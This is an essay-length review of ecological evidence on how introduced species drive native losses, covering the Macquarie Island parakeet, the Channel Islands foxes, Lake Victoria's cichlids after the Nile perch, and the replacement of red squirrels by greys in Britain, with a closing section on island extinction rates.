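Predators can also do more harm without becoming more numerous. Caudera, Viale and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Model Supporting a Hyperpredation Effect in the Apparent Competition*, studied foxes that hunt native European hares and introduced American cottontails. The cottontails may increase the number of foxes or just attract them to the places where hares rest.

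### The Macquarie Island parakeet

Macquarie Island, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, had its own form of parakeet, which nested among grass tussocks and ate invertebrates from heaps of seaweed. Taylor reconstructed its disappearance from the accounts of sealers and other visitors in *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct* (1979).

A Russian expedition found wild cats and dogs on the island in 1820. Sealers also ate the parakeets and caught them as pets. Yet castaways could still knock the birds down with stones in 1877, and a visitor found them very numerous in 1880, after they had lived with cats for at least 60 years.

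Sealers released rabbits in 1879, and within two years they were swarming at the northern end of the island. The last definite sighting of a parakeet was in early 1890. A visitor in 1894 found that cats were very numerous and had spread over the island in the previous few years.

Taylor's explanation is that rabbits fed the cats through the winter. Millions of seabirds fed the cats in summer, but most left afterwards, and few cats could survive until they returned. Rabbits were available all year, so more cats lived through the winter, when they also hunted the parakeets. Cats became rare again by 1909, when rabbits were also scarce, which fits this account. Ship rats can't have been responsible, because they almost certainly arrived after the parakeets had gone.

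Other predators make the case less clear. People introduced wekas, the predatory rails that also reached Big South Cape, in 1872 and released more in 1879, the same year they released rabbits. Wekas eat eggs and chicks, and by 1891 they were very numerous. Taylor suggested that young rabbits fed the wekas too, but the wekas might have multiplied without rabbits. Sealers also resumed regular visits in the 1870s.

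Nobody counted any of these animals, and Taylor's diagram of each species' rise and fall has no scale. A customs officer's letter from 1888 also fits the explanation poorly. He described rabbits as abundant at the northern end and still spreading, and only one of his informants had seen wild cats. Taylor reasonably replies that sealers seldom went inland, where the cats lived. Even so, the rabbits had little time to sustain cats across the rest of the island before the last parakeet sighting. Rabbits remain the best explanation for why the parakeets disappeared after living with cats for so long, but most of the evidence is about timing.

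### Pigs, eagles and island foxes

A similar process occurred on California's Channel Islands. The island fox, which lives only on these islands, had shared Santa Cruz Island with introduced pigs since the 1850s. Golden eagles visited from the mainland but, according to UC Davis' *Fox or Eagle*, began breeding on the islands only in the early 1990s. Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp (2001), in *Golden eagles, feral pigs, and insular carnivores*, concluded that the pigs had provided enough food for the eagles to settle. The eagles also ate foxes and nearly eliminated them. Island skunks, which compete with the foxes, then became more common.

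Gary Roemer had gone to Santa Cruz Island to study fox behaviour. In 1994 he found the first fox killed by an eagle, and the next year he saw the population begin to decline, according to UC Santa Cruz. In an interview, *Revisiting Roemer et al. 2002* (Sridhar, 2017), Roemer recalls that radio-collared foxes were dying while his trapping showed falling numbers. On neighbouring Santa Rosa, his team caught nine foxes where the same effort would normally have caught 20 to 40.

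*Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* reports that as few as seven eagles could have caused the foxes' original decline, and at least six pairs nested on Santa Cruz. Disease is an unlikely cause of the declines on the northern islands. Canine distemper killed about three-quarters of the foxes on Santa Catalina, farther south, but Roemer attributes the northern declines to eagles.

The golden eagles' role is therefore much better documented than that of the cats on Macquarie. The pigs' role is harder to isolate, because pigs had lived on Santa Cruz for about 140 years before golden eagles bred there. In the meantime, bald eagles, which drive other birds of prey out of their territories, had disappeared from the islands, which may have allowed golden eagles to settle. Introduced deer and elk also fed the golden eagles on Santa Rosa.

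We can't separate these causes by looking at the foxes' recovery either, because it followed four emergency measures. According to *Food habits of nesting golden eagles* (Collins and Latta, 2009), the National Park Service and The Nature Conservancy moved golden eagles away, bred foxes in captivity, reintroduced bald eagles and eradicated the pigs. In 2016, the US government removed the three northern subspecies from its endangered list. Roemer called theirs the fastest recovery of any mammal on the list.

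Removing only the pigs might have wiped out the foxes, because the pigs that had attracted the eagles were also giving them something else to eat. *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* reports that one pair of eagles ate more native prey after the pigs had gone, though this comes from a single nesting attempt.

### A rabbit disease in Australia

An accident in Australia provided a test in the opposite direction in 1995, when a virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease escaped and spread through the country's wild rabbits. *Rabbit biocontrol and landscape-scale recovery of threatened desert mammals* (Pedler, Brandle and colleagues, 2016) compared records of four small native mammals before and after the outbreak, across 615,000 square kilometres of South Australia.

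Rabbit numbers fell by 85% at one monitoring site and from 139 to 22 per square kilometre at another. Cat and fox numbers then fell too, and all four native mammals spread. The table gives their ranges in thousands of square kilometres. The total range is the area inside a boundary drawn around all the records, while the occupied area counts only the 10-kilometre squares that contain a record.

| Native mammal | Total range before | Total range after | Occupied area before | Occupied area after |
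|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinifex hopping mouse | 180 | 276–356 | 3 | 7–8 |
| Dusky hopping mouse | 23 | 105–130 | 2 | 6–11 |
| Plains mouse | 63 | 217–252 | 2 | 4–6 |
| Crest-tailed mulgara | 1 | 98–133 | 1 | 12–13 |

The occupied areas at least doubled, and they are a safer guide than the boundaries, which one distant record can greatly enlarge. Rain is unlikely to explain the increase, since most of the first 14 years after the outbreak were dry. Pedler's team also accounted for differences in search effort, since more searching could have produced more records.

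The virus spread everywhere, so rabbits did not stay abundant in any comparable region. It removed both a competitor for food and a food supply for predators, and Pedler and colleagues credit both effects. Bush Heritage Australia's *Rabbits threaten native wildlife* reports that southern hairy-nosed wombats also increased after rabbit control. Wombats eat grass and are far too large for a cat to kill, so their increase probably resulted from better grazing.

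The mulgara, a small marsupial predator, is better evidence for apparent competition because it doesn't compete with rabbits for plants. But more vegetation could have provided it with more insects and mice to eat. The results strongly suggest that rabbits were keeping native mammal numbers down, but they don't show how much of the harm came through cats and foxes.

A sudden loss of rabbits can also make predators turn to other prey. *An Emerging Infectious Disease Triggering Large-Scale Hyperpredation* extends the term "hyperpredation" to harm that follows a crash in the main prey. The Australian mammals did well over the following two decades, but a bad first year could easily go unnoticed in records grouped into such long periods.

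Abundant rabbits didn't protect burrowing bettongs from foxes that broke into their fenced reserves. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* reports heavy losses even where there were 700 rabbits for every bettong. Foxes killing in proportion to those numbers would have taken 14,000 rabbits for every 20 bettongs, so they were evidently far more likely to kill any given bettong than any given rabbit. The fences may have made escape harder. Because the foxes came from outside, these attacks also can't show that rabbits had increased the number of foxes.

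### How assessors record these losses

An assessor who found a parakeet's feathers in a cat's stomach would correctly list predation. A fact sheet from Australia's Threatened Species Recovery Hub attributes the loss of Macquarie Island's parakeet and native rail to "pest predation". If Taylor is right, the parakeet would have survived without the rabbits, but the term "predation" leaves out their role. Assessors may list rabbits only for damaging the vegetation, which is a separate harm.

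In the worked example, 250 birds survive with cats alone, 1,000 survive with rabbits alone, and none survive with both, so the extinction requires both species. Counts of extinctions by predator are therefore a poor guide to which introductions are safe, because a grazing animal that never harms native birds directly can sustain enough cats to wipe them out.

Someone who counted only rabbits and birds could make the opposite mistake and record competition for food, because they would see the birds decline as the rabbits increased. Nearly all the extinctions that Sax and Gaines linked to competition also involved predation, so some of those competitors may have harmed native species by feeding a predator. Nobody has worked out how many entries either mistake affects.

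Taylor applied the lesson to Antipodes Island, south-east of New Zealand, which had two parakeet species of its own and introduced mice but no cats. Taylor warned in 1979 that if cats arrived, the mice, which appeared fairly harmless, could feed them through the winter. New Zealand's Department of Conservation later poisoned the mice and declared the island free of them in 2018.

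## The Nile perch and the cichlid fishes of Lake Victoria

Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, call the collapse of this East African lake's cichlids the largest mass extinction scientists have witnessed. Cichlids are a family of mostly freshwater fish that includes the tilapias. Biologists at first blamed the Nile perch, a predator that grows to almost two metres, which people released into the lake in the 1950s. Others have since blamed pollution, fishing or competition from the perch.

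### The lake before the perch

Lake Victoria, which Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share, covers 68,800 square kilometres, nearly as much as the Republic of Ireland, but is at most about 70 metres deep. Most of its fish species were haplochromines, a group of mainly small cichlids. Witte, Kishe-Machumu and colleagues put the number of haplochromine species found only in the lake at about 500 (*The Fish Fauna of Lake Victoria during a Century of Human Induced Perturbations*), while Balirwa, Chapman and colleagues put it above 600 (*Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin*, 2003).

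Some haplochromines scraped algae off rocks, while others crushed snails or ate the scales or parasites of other fish. The fish-eating and insect-eating groups had the most species, but at depths of 6–20 metres about three-quarters of the haplochromines by weight fed on either debris or plankton. Females carry their eggs and young in their mouths, which limits brood size, so a population can't quickly replace heavy losses.

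These species evolved fast. The lake dried out near the end of the last ice age and refilled some 15,000 to 17,000 years ago. DNA comparisons suggest that the haplochromine lineages are 100,000 to 400,000 years old, so their ancestors must have survived elsewhere, perhaps in Lake Kivu to the west. Many of the species could still have formed after the lake refilled.

### Why people released the perch

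Fishing had already depleted the native tilapias, the larger cichlids that most people around the lake preferred to eat. Witte and colleagues report that a 50-metre gill net caught 50–100 of them a night in 1905, but fewer than one every two nights by 1970. British colonial officials wanted a fish they could sell that would feed on the small, bony haplochromines. They ignored ecologists' warnings, according to African Arguments' *Why Lake Victoria’s “saviour fish” is now the one that needs saving*.

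Nile perch were released in the Ugandan part of the lake in 1954, and official releases followed in 1962 and 1963, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Nile perch population explosion studied*. Nile tilapia and three other tilapias were also introduced. The perch stayed scarce until about 1980, when they surged in Kenya's Nyanza Gulf. They reached the Mwanza Gulf, at the Tanzanian end of the lake, in large numbers in 1982 and 1983.

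One explanation for the delay is that haplochromines held the perch back, probably by eating their eggs and larvae and competing with young perch for food. Fishing had thinned out the haplochromines in the Nyanza Gulf by the early 1970s, which may have let more young perch survive. If so, at first the perch were partly benefiting from a decline that people had caused, and they later became a cause of decline themselves. Andrea Downing argued in 2012 that steady exponential growth is enough to explain the delay. A population that doubled every year for 25 years would be at only 3% of its final size after 20, and few people would have noticed it.

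### Where the figure of 200 species comes from

The Mwanza Gulf is the only part of the lake where biologists had recorded haplochromines species by species, with the same methods, since before the perch arrived. They caught at least 123 species at a series of trawling stations there, and about 80 (65%) disappeared from the catches after 1986. In 1992, Frans Witte's team applied that result to the 300 or so species then known from the whole lake and estimated that about 200 had disappeared or were threatened with extinction.

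Later writers often left out "or were threatened". *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* states that the perch drove more than 200 species extinct. Ngoepe and colleagues put the loss at about 40% of the lake's endemic cichlids, which is 200 divided by the 500 species now known. If the whole lake had lost species at the same rate as the Mwanza Gulf, it would have lost about 325. But the gulf may not be typical, because trawlers had been supplying haplochromines to a fishmeal factory there since 1976.

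Taxonomists had never formally described many of the missing fish. Field workers told them apart by male colour and small differences in shape, and gave them working names such as "matumbi hunter". Some geneticists doubted that they were separate species, but later studies found no sign of interbreeding between many of those that lived side by side.

Adding 200 lost cichlid species to the 935 extinctions that Blackburn and colleagues took from the Red List would raise the global total by about a fifth, assuming none was already on the list. Assessors rarely list a species that has no formal name.

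### The evidence against the perch

The perch spread from the Nyanza Gulf in waves. Goudswaard (2006), in *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution*, found that the haplochromines' decline accelerated in one area after another, after perch had increased there. Haplochromine catches fell almost to zero in deep water and at middle depths. Some haplochromines persisted close to shore, where perch were less common, but many species disappeared there too. They declined least along rocky shores and in papyrus swamps, which have few perch.

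Haplochromines also vanished from places where nobody had fished for them, so fishing can't be the whole explanation. Pollution could be the main cause only if it reached each part of the lake in roughly the same order as the perch and spared the same refuges. In the Mwanza Gulf, however, trawling probably caused most of the decline up to 1984, and the perch the collapse that followed.

Stomach contents similarly show that the spreading perch ate mostly haplochromines. When the haplochromines ran out, the perch switched to shrimps, their own young and dagaa, a small silvery native fish. They ate haplochromines again when some species returned in the 1990s. Stomach contents can't prove that a predator caused a decline, but they show why the perch didn't starve once the haplochromines had gone. Shrimps and dagaa had multiplied, probably because haplochromines no longer ate the young shrimps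 or competed with the dagaa for plankton. The total weight of dagaa rose about fourfold. Adult perch could therefore remain numerous while the last haplochromines were rare, as a generalist predator can in the models.

*Collapse and reorganization of a food web of Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria* reconstructs the gulf's food web as it was in 1977, 1987 and 2005. By 1987, Nile perch, Nile tilapia, dagaa and a native shrimp dominated the food web.

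### Whether the introduced fish were competitors

Matthew McGee and Peter Wainwright suggested that the perch could also have harmed fish-eating cichlids by competing with them for prey. All cichlids have a second set of jaws in the throat, which can crush snails and plants but leaves little room for swallowing large prey. Perch have no such jaws. The Fish Site reports that a perch swallows a fish within a few minutes, while a cichlid of the same size takes many hours. Perch could therefore eat far more of the fish that both needed.

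Slow swallowing can help explain why fish-eating cichlids did badly, but most haplochromines by weight ate debris or plankton, and they collapsed too. Even the fish-eaters were small enough for perch to eat, so the feeding experiments can't show whether they starved or were eaten. Wainwright went too far in telling UC Davis that the work "overturns the long-held belief" that the perch caused the extinctions mainly by eating the cichlids.

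Competition from the introduced Nile tilapia explains the loss of Lake Victoria's two native tilapias better than predation by Nile perch does. Nile tilapia had almost completely replaced the native species before perch came to dominate the lake. Nile tilapia breed more successfully, eat a wider range of food, and may also be more aggressive. But fishing had already made the native species scarce, and biologists have only inferred that competition then eliminated them. At least one of the two, the Singida tilapia, survives in smaller lakes nearby, so it disappeared from Lake Victoria but is not extinct.

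### Pollution and murky water

Nutrients from farms, cleared land and growing towns have been enriching the lake since about the 1920s, making algae grow faster. By the 1990s, algae were producing about twice as much organic matter as in the 1960s. As in the Great Lakes, decaying algae used up oxygen. The lake had also warmed, and a more stable layer of warm water at the surface kept oxygen from reaching the depths. When water without oxygen rose suddenly, it killed large numbers of fish. *Multiple stressors cause rapid ecosystem change in Lake Victoria* (Hecky, Mugidde and colleagues, 2010) considers these changes together with intensive fishing, introduced species and a warming climate.

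Lack of oxygen is a poor explanation for the haplochromines' disappearance. Goudswaard points out that most of them tolerate low oxygen fairly well, while perch and dagaa are thought to be sensitive to it. If low oxygen had determined which fish survived, the haplochromines should have done better than the perch.

Murky water may also have caused species to interbreed and merge, which can happen without any fish dying early. Many closely related haplochromines can interbreed and produce fertile young, but seldom do so in clear water because females choose males by colour. In aquarium tests, Ole Seehausen and Jacques van Alphen found that females of two such species preferred males of their own species under white light but not under light that hid the difference in colour. In 1997, Seehausen and two colleagues reported that clearer parts of the lake had more species living together, and that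 fish in murky places were duller and harder to assign to a species.

Interbreeding is consistent with the evidence from the rocky shores, where perch are scarce and biologists have seen apparent hybrids, but not with that from the open water of the Mwanza Gulf, where haplochromines nearly disappeared and biologists saw no sign of merging. The trawls recorded a collapse in the number of fish, which interbreeding doesn't explain because it reduces the number of species. Biologists first noticed the hybrids several years after the perch boom.

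Brian Marshall, a fisheries biologist, blamed the perch in a 2018 reanalysis. He and others had argued earlier that haplochromines declined only after the perch began to spread, and that the destruction of the haplochromines then disrupted the lake's food webs. On this view, the perch boom caused some of the change in the water. But the loss of algae-eating fish is unlikely to have caused the algal blooms, since fish had been eating less than 5% of what the algae produced each day, according to Witte and colleagues.

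The causes probably acted together, but the main one differed from place to place. Perch are the most likely main cause of the crash offshore. Murky water better explains the losses along rocky shores, and fishing did serious damage in a few gulfs.

### What fossil teeth have added

Fish shed teeth throughout their lives, and some survive in the mud on the lake bed. *A continuous fish fossil record reveals key insights into adaptive radiation* describes 7,623 teeth from four sites, spanning the whole period since the lake refilled. *Fossil evidence for trait diversification in an adaptive radiation* (2025) uses cores from the same area, but covers how the fish diversified rather than why they disappeared.

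Ngoepe and colleagues studied two sediment cores from the Mwanza Gulf covering the last 200 years. They cut each core into one-centimetre slices and identified 635 teeth. At the site nearer the shore, haplochromine teeth became more common until about 1954 and then declined, while tilapia teeth began to decline in about 1939. At the site farther out, haplochromine teeth had been declining since the early nineteenth century.

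In both cores, the haplochromines began to decline well before the perch boom, so Ngoepe and colleagues conclude that pollution started the decline and that perch may have sped it up. The inshore core supports this, but the offshore core is a problem for their explanation as well, because the decline there began about a century before the pollution. The offshore trend is also weak, accounting for only 16% of the variation between slices.

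The teeth can't show when particular species died out, because researchers can match them only to broad groups of fish. Two cores from one gulf, with an average of 11 teeth per slice, are also a small sample. Ngoepe and colleagues could not confidently identify a single perch tooth, even though perch had filled the gulf's trawl nets in the 1980s, so the method can miss a very common fish. A 1969 survey of the whole lake estimated that it still held 600,000 tonnes of haplochromines, about 80% of the bottom-dwelling fish. Haplochromines may well have been declining for decades before perch became common, but they had not collapsed.

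DNA from living fish points to a later date. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* found signs that four species shrank to small populations starting in the 1970s or 1980s and recovered in the 1990s or 2000s. The matumbi hunter, which eats the eggs and young of other fish, showed the most severe drop. These dates match the perch boom, but the water was also becoming murkier in those years.

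### The species that came back

Heavy fishing reduced the number of perch in the 1990s, and some haplochromines returned to the middle depths. By 2000, fishers in Tanzania were landing 17,000 tonnes of haplochromines a year, up from almost none in the late 1980s. No one removed the perch as an experiment, but the recovery is further evidence that perch had been keeping haplochromine numbers down.

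Most of the fish that returned ate plankton or debris, and only about 30% of the species in each of these groups recovered. According to Goudswaard, plankton-eaters in the Mwanza Gulf became about as abundant as they had been in the 1970s, but they included three species instead of 12. Biologists sampled the gulf frequently between 1987 and 2011 but did not catch many of the more specialized fish again, such as those that ate scales, parasites or prawns.

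The survivors have also changed. *Haplochromis pyrrhocephalus*, a plankton-eater that is now the most common haplochromine in the gulf, had 64% more gill surface and a smaller head in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Larger gills help a fish live in water with little oxygen, and a smaller head helps it swim quickly away from predators. Witte and colleagues suspect a mixture of natural selection, interbreeding and the direct effects of growing up in different conditions.

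A few years without a catch were therefore poor evidence that a species had gone extinct. Some species missing from the main lake, or fish very like them, live in small neighbouring lakes that the perch never reached. Extinction is more likely for specialist species that nobody has caught in decades, but a rare fish could still survive among rocks where trawlers can't go. A species that has merged with another won't return as a separate species, even if fishing reduces the number of perch.

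### Why the lake resembles an island

A lake is as isolated as an island for fish that can't cross land. Waterfalls kept the Nile perch out of Lake Victoria until people carried it past them, much as the sea kept rats off Big South Cape. The haplochromines had native predators, including catfish and other cichlids, but none like the perch. Once perch had spread through the open water, the species that lived there had nowhere else to go. Rocks, swamps and neighbouring lakes were refuges from the perch, as rat-free islets were from rats.

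Unlike the rats, the perch made people money. Fishers landed about 100,000 tonnes of fish a year from the lake in the 1960s, more than 500,000 by the late 1980s, and about a million between 2005 and 2007. The 2003 catch was worth at least $540 million at landing, and exports earned another $240 million. About 1.2 million people depended on the fishery directly or indirectly. But the catch grew partly because people fished much more, and between 1990 and 2000 the perch catch per boat in Kenya fell from about 80 to 45 kilograms a day. People also burned firewood to smoke and fry the perch, which sped up the clearing of forest around the lake.

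Few people around the lake would therefore want to eliminate the perch, even if they could. Balirwa and colleagues suggested catching enough perch to keep haplochromines abundant, because in a model perch grew fastest on a diet of haplochromines. Goudswaard doubted that abundant haplochromines and a productive perch fishery were so easily compatible, because the haplochromines may eat so many young perch that the fishery suffers. He did not know at what density this would begin.

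## Grey and red squirrels in Britain

Grey squirrels now occupy most of the land in England and Wales where red squirrels used to live. Greys are larger than reds and eat much the same food, and ecologists often cite them as the standard example of an introduced competitor replacing a native one. Greys also carry a virus that kills reds, so competition may not be the only cause of the reds' decline.

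### How greys replaced reds

The first recorded release of grey squirrels was in 1876, at Henbury Park in Cheshire. *Interactions between native and invasive species* (Wauters, Lurz and colleagues, 2023) gives the number released as four, while ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) gives it as two. At least eight more introductions from North America followed, and people moved greys to new places within Britain and Ireland about 19 times before 1930. Many of these people were landowners who wanted to decorate their estates. By the mid-1980s, greys lived throughout central and southern England, Wales and the Scottish lowlands.

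Red squirrels had already declined in Britain before grey squirrels arrived. According to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*, reds almost disappeared from Scotland in the eighteenth century, probably because of woodland clearance, a colder climate and possibly disease. People restocked Scotland with reds from England and Scandinavia, and the species reached its widest British range around 1900. It then declined, slowly at first and steeply from the 1920s. Because reds had collapsed once without greys, a loss of reds isn't enough to show that greys caused it.

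Britain now has about 2.7 million grey squirrels, according to the UK government's *Grey squirrel policy statement* (2026), and 287,000 reds, according to ShootingUK. Only about 38,900 of the reds live in England, where they survive on the Isle of Wight, on islands in Poole Harbour and in scattered parts of the north. Most of the rest live in Scotland. The Independent's *Grey squirrels could be given contraceptives to control invasive species* (2026) gives the 38,900 figure without saying that it covers only England.

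The red squirrel has disappeared from most of England and Wales, but it still lives across Europe and northern Asia, so a count of global extinctions would not include the British losses. If the species had lived only in England and Wales, it would now survive in a few places where the sea or regular culling keeps grey squirrels out.

### Competition for food

Grey squirrels do not drive red squirrels out by force. In northern Italy, Lucas Wauters and John Gurnell compared a wood containing both species with one containing only reds. They reported in 1999 that greys rarely interacted with reds and did not disrupt their mating chases. Reds avoided greys no more than they avoided each other. Wauters and colleagues conclude that interference competition can be dismissed as the cause of the replacement.

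Competition for food is more plausible. A grey squirrel weighs about twice as much as a red and needs more energy. It also stores more fat in autumn, gaining 17–23% in weight in deciduous woods, compared with about 10% for a red. Greys also digest acorns better. Acorns contain a lot of tannin, which reds tolerate poorly. When Robert Kenward and Jessica Holm fed captive squirrels on acorns, the greys thrived, while the reds had a digestive efficiency of only 59% and several died. This difference is better documented than the common explanation that greys succeed because they eat acorns before they ripen.

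Greys also take food that reds have stored. Both species bury nuts in autumn and dig them up over the winter and spring. In the Italian study, reds without grey neighbours recovered almost all the energy in the food they had buried, while reds living among greys recovered only 66%. The reds whose ranges overlapped most with greys ate less in spring and weighed less. This could reduce breeding, because female reds that recover more buried seeds breed better in summer. Nobody has tested whether reds also take food stored by greys.

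The most serious effect is on young reds. Researchers compared two conifer plantations in northern England and found that adult reds survived and bred about equally well with and without greys. But only 13% of young reds joined the population where greys lived, compared with 50% where there were no greys. Wauters, Lurz and Gurnell (2000) also found that young reds grew less well beside greys, and that 41% of young greys at the shared site joined the population there. In 2004, Gurnell and colleagues again found that the main problem was that too few young reds joined the population.

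Suppose 100 adult red squirrels produce 150 young in a year and 23 of the adults die. If half the young join the population, the 75 recruits more than replace the dead. If only 13% do, there are about 20 recruits and the population shrinks by 3 or 4%.

The outcome depends on the type of woodland. Greys reach their highest densities in oak woods, while reds do relatively well in large conifer forests, where the seeds are small and a light animal can reach the cones more easily. In Craigvinean Forest in Scotland, the two species lived together for up to 30 years, with greys preferring strips of mixed woodland along streams and reds preferring Norway spruce. Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, suggest that habitat affects how quickly greys replace reds. In the competition model, $\alpha$ is probably lower in spruce than in oak.

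### A virus that kills only one of them

In the 1980s, veterinary scientists identified squirrelpox, the disease that greys pass to reds. Infected reds develop sores around the eyes, lips and chin, and usually die within about two weeks. Greys, the reservoir host, produce antibodies but almost never become ill. In 2002, Tompkins, Sainsbury and colleagues confirmed that the virus was highly pathogenic in reds but had no detectable effect on the health of greys. The virus also occurs in North American greys, according to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*, so it probably came to Britain with them.

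For years, biologists doubted that squirrelpox mattered much because they seldom found sick red squirrels. *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (Tompkins, White and Boots, 2003) tested that reasoning with a model of five equations, which tracked healthy and infected reds, and healthy, infected and recovered greys. In the model, the two species competed for resources, and greys passed on a virus that killed only reds.

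In the model, greys replaced reds faster with the virus than without it, even though few animals were infected at any one time. Infected reds die quickly, so if the virus killed 500 over a year and each was ill for two weeks, only about 19 would be ill on an average day. With competition alone, the model did not reproduce how fast reds had disappeared from Norfolk. *Mathematical modelling drives conservation efforts and policy to prevent squirrelpox spread*, by the modellers' universities, describes the policy consequences, which include trapping greys in parts of Scotland where the virus appears and creating 18 strongholds for reds.

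The most direct field evidence on squirrelpox comes from woodland on the Sefton coast, north of Liverpool. Chantrey, Dale and colleagues counted red squirrels and did post-mortems on dead ones before, during and after an outbreak in 2006–2008. The population fell by up to 90%, and they identified squirrelpox as the cause from the post-mortems. Competition that mainly reduces how many young squirrels join the population couldn't have killed so many adults so quickly.

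### How much faster reds disappear

Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, studied Cumbria, in north-west England, as greys spread across it between 1993 and 2003. They mapped museum records and public sightings in two-kilometre squares. Reds and greys overlapped in 166 squares, for an average of 3.3 years. Each extra year of overlap raised the odds of finding a diseased red in a square by about 84%. (The text of the paper says the odds rose 2.3-fold, but that figure matches its result for infected greys, which was not statistically significant.)

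They also compared how quickly reds lost ground in four regions:

| Region | Squirrelpox in greys | Red squirrel range lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk | Yes | 92 km² |
| Cumbria | Yes | 76 km² |
| Scotland | No | 4.4 km² |
| Italy | No | 3.6 km² |

From these figures, Rushton and colleagues calculated that reds declined 17–25 times as fast where the virus was present. That range is too precise for the evidence. The area lost each year depends on how fast greys are spreading and how much land reds occupied to begin with, and the table adjusts for neither.

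Later Italian data suggest a much smaller difference. Wauters and colleagues report that between 1970 and 2010, reds disappeared from 62% of the squares in a 2,016 km² area colonized by greys in Piedmont, north-west Italy. Reds therefore lost roughly 31 km² a year, almost nine times the earlier Italian figure. By that measure, reds in Norfolk and Cumbria declined only two to three times as fast as those in Piedmont.

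How long the two species overlap is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the size of the region. The overlap averaged 3.3 years in Cumbria and lasted 30 years at Craigvinean. But the Cumbrian study covered only ten years, so it couldn't have recorded a 30-year overlap, and Craigvinean's conifers favoured reds. The Cumbrian team also assumed that reds had gone from a square after the last sighting, so the measured overlap would be too short if people had stopped reporting reds that were still there.

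The same team built a model that simulated each squirrel individually in woodland mapped from satellite images. Squirrels bred, died and moved between woods. In each two-week step, chance determined which animals met an infected squirrel, caught the virus and died. The model left out competition for food, yet some versions closely matched the real decline of reds.

The virus could therefore have caused the decline in Cumbria by itself, but the match doesn't show that competition had no effect. Nobody had measured how often squirrels met or infected one another, so the team tried 100 combinations of values and looked for those that fitted. In an earlier model of Norfolk, either competition or the virus could have eliminated the reds.

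### Where reds vanished without squirrelpox

Squirrelpox is absent from mainland Europe, so it can't explain the loss of reds in Piedmont. Reds also declined in parts of Scotland where greys had arrived and tests had found no virus. These cases are the best evidence that competition with greys can eliminate local populations of reds.

Competition may not be the only cause of even the Italian losses. Greys there pass a parasitic worm to reds, and infected reds are less likely to survive. The British Ecological Society reported that Francesca Santicchia and colleagues also found that the presence of greys raises stress hormones in reds. The worm may have killed some reds, but the poor recruitment of young reds, which researchers also found in England, is more consistent with competition for food.

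On this evidence, an introduced competitor can remove a native species from a large region over several decades or a century, and a disease it carries can make the loss much faster. Nobody knows how much competition and disease each contributed to the early losses in Britain, because red squirrels had been declining for about 80 years before anyone identified the virus.

### Removing greys, with and without predators

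On the Welsh island of Anglesey, conservationists began trapping greys in 1998, when only about 40 reds were left. By the mid-2010s they had removed the greys, and the island had about 700 reds, some descended from released animals. The recovery shows that greys had been keeping red numbers down, but not whether competition or disease was more important, because trapping removed both.

A native predator, the pine marten, has had a similar effect elsewhere. This tree-climbing relative of the stoat had disappeared from most of Britain and Ireland by the twentieth century, largely because people killed it. Greys therefore spread through woods without one of their most dangerous potential predators.

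As martens recovered in Ireland, greys declined. Emma Sheehy and Colin Lawton reported in 2014 that greys had become scarce in the Irish midlands and that reds had returned after an absence of about 30 years. Between 2007 and 2019, the greys' range in Ireland shrank by 41% and the reds' range grew by 51%. Greys disappeared from 85% of the ten-kilometre squares they had shared with martens in 2007.

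Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, looked for the same pattern in three regions of Scotland. They put out 223 feeders with sticky strips under the lids to collect hair from visiting animals. They identified 42 individual martens from DNA in the hair and estimated how heavily martens used the woodland around each feeder. Greys were less likely, and reds more likely, to live where martens were most active.

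The study was a survey, so some other feature of those woods could have affected both squirrels. The region with the most recent marten arrivals also had the most grey culling, but the pattern held within regions, and culling removed only a small share of the greys. The changes over time in Ireland make another explanation less likely.

Grey squirrels may be easier for pine martens to catch because they don't recognize the danger. When researchers put marten scent on feeders in Northern Ireland, reds visited less often and became more watchful, while greys fed as before and became less watchful. Sheehy and colleagues found greys in marten droppings from Ireland about six times as often as reds (15.6% against 2.5%).

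A later Irish study found that martens benefited reds in native broadleaf woods but reduced their numbers in plantations of non-native conifers, which are often reds' refuges from greys. Greys may survive in towns, where martens are scarce, and could keep the virus circulating there.

The *Grey squirrel policy statement*, published in January 2026, says that managing greys has stopped the reds' range from shrinking in northern England. Volunteer groups did 80% of the control work reported there in 2024. The government also supports research into a contraceptive that greys would eat from feeders other animals can't use. The contraceptive is about five years away, according to ShootingUK. Officials are watching whether the 35 martens released in the Forest of Dean, in western England, between 2019 and 2021 will reduce greys as martens did in Ireland.

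In April 2026, the environment minister Mary Creagh said the government was paying landowners £60 per hectare to control greys (*Squirrels*). By November, it had committed £755,655 a year, according to ShootingUK's *Grey squirrel control payments* (2026). At that rate, the money would cover about 12,600 hectares, or around 1% of England's woodland. In the Cumbrian model from 2005, people had to kill more than 60% of the greys every year, in every wood they occupied, to stop them from replacing reds.

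## Why island species are lost more often

Islands make up about 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of the bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions known since 1500 (Holmes, Spatz and colleagues, 2019, *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*). *Globally threatened vertebrates on islands with invasive species* (Spatz, Zilliacus and colleagues, 2017) puts the islands' share of all known extinctions at 61%.

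Islands have lost more than 50 times as many species per square kilometre as continents, but this figure exaggerates the difference in risk because islands have many species for their size. Fernández Palacios (2021) estimates that they hold about 20% of the Earth's biodiversity. It is fairer to compare the share of species lost, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. Of the 7,569 land vertebrate species that live only on islands, 236 (3.1%) have gone extinct since 1500, compared with 72 (0.3%) of the other 24,296. By this measure, island species were about ten times as likely to disappear.

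Island birds may be no easier to kill than mainland birds, but an island species can still be more likely to go extinct because all of its members live in one place. A tenfold difference, though still large, therefore doesn't show that island animals are weaker.

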